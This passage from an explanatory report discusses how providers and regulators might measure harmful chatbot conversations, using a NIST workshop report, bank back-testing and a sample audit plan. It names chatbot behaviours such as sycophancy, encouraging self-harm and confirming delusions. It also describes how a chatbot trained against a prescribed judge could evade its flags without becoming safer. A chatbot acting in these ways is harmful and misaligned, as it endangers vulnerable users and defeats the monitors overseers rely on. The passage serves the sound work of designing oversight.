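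Practitioners also often don't know what to measure. One workshop participant said it was "often unclear what exactly to monitor and how". The problem seems worst for effects on people. Participants asked how to track design patterns such as sycophancy, or changes in users' behaviour over time, and one said the field wasn't thinking enough about how people and AI systems influence each other. Such effects made up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the literature, which could mean research has neglected them.

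One participant called measuring and recording uncertainty extremely important and "underappreciated, in fact, ignored". That fits the published figures on distress among ChatGPT users, which came without error rates or intervals. However, this is a single comment, and the report doesn't measure how many providers ignore uncertainty.

The same caution applies to the other findings. The researchers chose most of the experts for the two small workshops, took notes instead of recordings, and did not ask everyone the same survey questions. The review included papers only up to June 2025, so it predates most of the work on conversation-level detection covered here. The report is good evidence that experienced people find these problems serious, but it can't show how common each one is.

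It also doesn't recommend a method or provide an official measurement standard that regulators could copy. NIST's *New Report*, a web summary of the findings, lists open questions that include how often to monitor and how monitoring relates to auditing.

### Should regulators prescribe the method?

The first argument for leaving the method open is that uses differ widely. Rao and colleagues cite several papers that make this point, including one by Srikumar and colleagues, who observe that the effectiveness of monitoring measures varies across sectors. A search for dangerous instructions may need only one reply, while monitoring a companion chatbot may require months of conversations, so no single aggregation rule would suit both.

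Methods are also changing quickly. Manheim and colleagues, whom the NIST report quotes, argue that standards written today are unlikely to be sufficient in a year. The history of accumulation scores supports this argument. If a regulator had required the weighted sum that Mishra and colleagues first proposed, providers would have had to use a monitor that did little better than guessing on its own benchmark.

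Participants in NIST's workshops also raised Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less reliable once people are under pressure to improve their scores on it. If a regulator limited harmful replies as a share of all replies, a provider could halve its rate by making the chatbot split each harmless answer into two messages. It could also train its chatbot against a prescribed judge until the judge no longer flagged its replies, whether or not they had become safer.

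However, Morales and colleagues, also cited in the NIST report, warn that without standard metrics, measures of performance can be misleading. One workshop participant complained that metrics are calculated differently for every use case, which makes it hard to build common monitoring tools. Others asked why anyone should trust companies to monitor their own compliance after so many failures to comply.

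That mistrust is more reasonable because providers can choose the unit. The same week of conversations can give a rate of 0.015% per message or 0.5% per user, and a provider under commercial pressure has a reason to publish the lower one. It can also choose a favourable period, leave out temporary chats, or raise the threshold for severity. Each choice might be defensible by itself, but outsiders couldn't tell how much the choices together had lowered the figure.

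Supporters of flexibility and supporters of standardisation are mostly worried about different parts of the process. The case for flexibility is strongest in detection, where providers choose a classifier, combine turn scores and decide when to raise an alarm, while the case for standardisation is strongest in reporting. A regulator could require every provider of a companion chatbot to report the share of active users who had at least one harmful conversation in a month, with error rates and an uncertainty interval. The regulator would set a common definition of harm but let providers choose how to find those conversations.

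Goodhart's law would still apply to the reported rate, but providers would have fewer ways to game it if outsiders labelled a random sample. Splitting messages would not change the share of users affected, and training against the provider's own judge would not fool the outside reviewers. A provider could still neglect harms outside the definition, so regulators would have to review the definition regularly. Comparisons between very different products would remain doubtful. For example, a mental health app will have more users in crisis than a coding assistant, even if it treats them better.

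### How bank regulation combines the two

Bank regulators already specify the risk measure while letting banks use their own models. The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors, sets standards that its members write into national rules. Its current standard for trading losses requires banks to calculate conditional value at risk, which Basel calls expected shortfall, over the worst 2.5% of cases. A bank may use its own model for this if its supervisor approves the model, and otherwise must use the regulator's formula.

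The standard also specifies how to test the model, which is called back-testing. Each day, the model predicts a loss that the bank should exceed on only 1% of days. The bank then counts the exceptions, which are days when its actual loss was larger than predicted, over about 250 trading days. An accurate model should produce 2.5 exceptions on average. Up to four have no effect. With five or more, the bank must hold more capital, because the multiplier on its capital requirement rises from 1.5 to a maximum of 2 at ten exceptions.

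The test is simple and fairly powerful. An accurate model has about an 11% chance of producing five or more exceptions. That chance rises to 87% for a model that underestimates losses enough for exceptions to occur on 3% of days.

A regulator could test a chatbot provider's published rate in much the same way. Suppose the provider states that 0.1% of conversations are harmful. Outside reviewers would learn little from 250 random conversations, because they would find no harmful ones 78% of the time if the stated rate were correct and 47% of the time if the true rate were three times as high. With 2,500 conversations, they would expect 2.5 harmful ones, and five or more would be a warning, the same numbers as for banks. For a harm with a stated rate of 0.01%, they would need 25,000 conversations.

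The first problem with the analogy is that the evidence is less reliable. A bank knows what it lost each day, while a reviewer has to judge whether a conversation was harmful. Suppose reviewers recognise every harmful conversation but wrongly mark one harmless conversation in 1,000. In a sample of 2,500 with an expected 2.5 harmful conversations, they would mark five on average, and a provider with an accurate rate would fail the test 56% of the time. Regulators would need a second reading of every conversation marked as harmful, or a test that allows for the reviewers' errors.

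Banks also measure all trading losses in money, whereas chatbot harms have no common unit. A regulator could therefore back-test the rate of each harm but not a total, because the total would depend on the choice of severity weights.

The bank test also uses about a year of data, while chatbot providers may replace a model several times in that period. A test that pooled conversations across models could penalise a provider for a fault it had already fixed, or miss a new fault because of months of good results from an older model. Reviewers would therefore have to label enough conversations from each major release, which is possible for harms that occur at a rate of 0.1% but expensive for much rarer ones.

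Basel's approach also didn't prevent large errors. In the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009, many banks' trading losses far exceeded the capital the rules then required. The Basel Committee has since replaced value at risk with expected shortfall as the basis for capital, partly because value at risk doesn't measure how bad the worst losses are. In 2013, the committee also reported that large banks had calculated very different risk figures for the same hypothetical portfolios, so prescribing a common measure hadn't made their results fully comparable.

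That exercise may be the most useful part of the analogy. A regulator could give every provider the same set of labelled conversations and compare how many each provider's system counts as harmful. Differences would come from the providers' methods, not their users. The set would have to stay secret and change regularly, or providers could tune their systems to it. It would also need real conversations, since several detectors have done much worse on real chats than on synthetic ones.

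### A measurement plan that an auditor could check

A provider can decide these details without waiting for a regulator. Suppose a general chatbot has 5 million conversations a month, and its provider wants to know how often the chatbot encourages self-harm or confirms a user's delusions.

| Part of the plan | What the provider does | What an auditor can check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Definition | Writes a policy with examples and gives each version a date | Whether reviewers used the right version |
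| Unit | Counts whole conversations, including temporary chats, that finished in the month | Whether the list of conversations is complete |
| Sample | Draws 20,000 conversations at random | Whether the same random numbers, supplied by the auditor, give the same sample |
| Labels | Has a person read each one, and a second person confirm every harmful one | Whether independent readers agree on a subsample |
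| Errors | Mixes in 200 conversations already known to be harmful | How many of the 200 the reviewers recognised |
| Action | Starts an investigation if reviewers find 20 or more | What the provider did, and when |
| Changes | Uses the old and new methods side by side for three months | Whether a fall in the rate came from the new method |

Suppose reviewers find 12 harmful conversations in the sample of 20,000 and recognise 180 of the 200 known ones, a recall of 90%. The estimated rate is 12 / (20,000 × 0.9) = 0.067%, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.03% to 0.12%. The provider would publish both the rate and the interval.

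The limit of 20 comes from the provider's past results. If reviewers normally find about ten harmful conversations a month, chance alone would produce 20 or more in about 0.35% of months. Over twelve monthly checks, the chance of a false alarm is about 4%. If the rate doubled, the chance of detecting the increase in the first month would be 53%, and if it tripled, 98%. At two minutes per conversation, the first reading would take about 670 hours a month, the work of four to five full-time reviewers.

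This plan should satisfy clause 9.1 of ISO/IEC 42001, because it specifies what to measure, how and when, and it produces evidence. The same structure would suit a monitoring plan for a high-risk system under Article 72 of the EU AI Act, though the provider would also have to cover the Act's other requirements, such as those on accuracy and cybersecurity. The plan would not replace the referral count under SB 243 or the Code of Practice's assessment of catastrophic risks, which are much too rare to measure with a sample like this.

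The plan also misses harm that appears only across several conversations. To look for it, the provider could sample 1,000 users each quarter and have reviewers read 30 days of each user's conversations, with strict limits on access. If the reviewers found no harm, the provider could rule out rates above about 0.3% of users.
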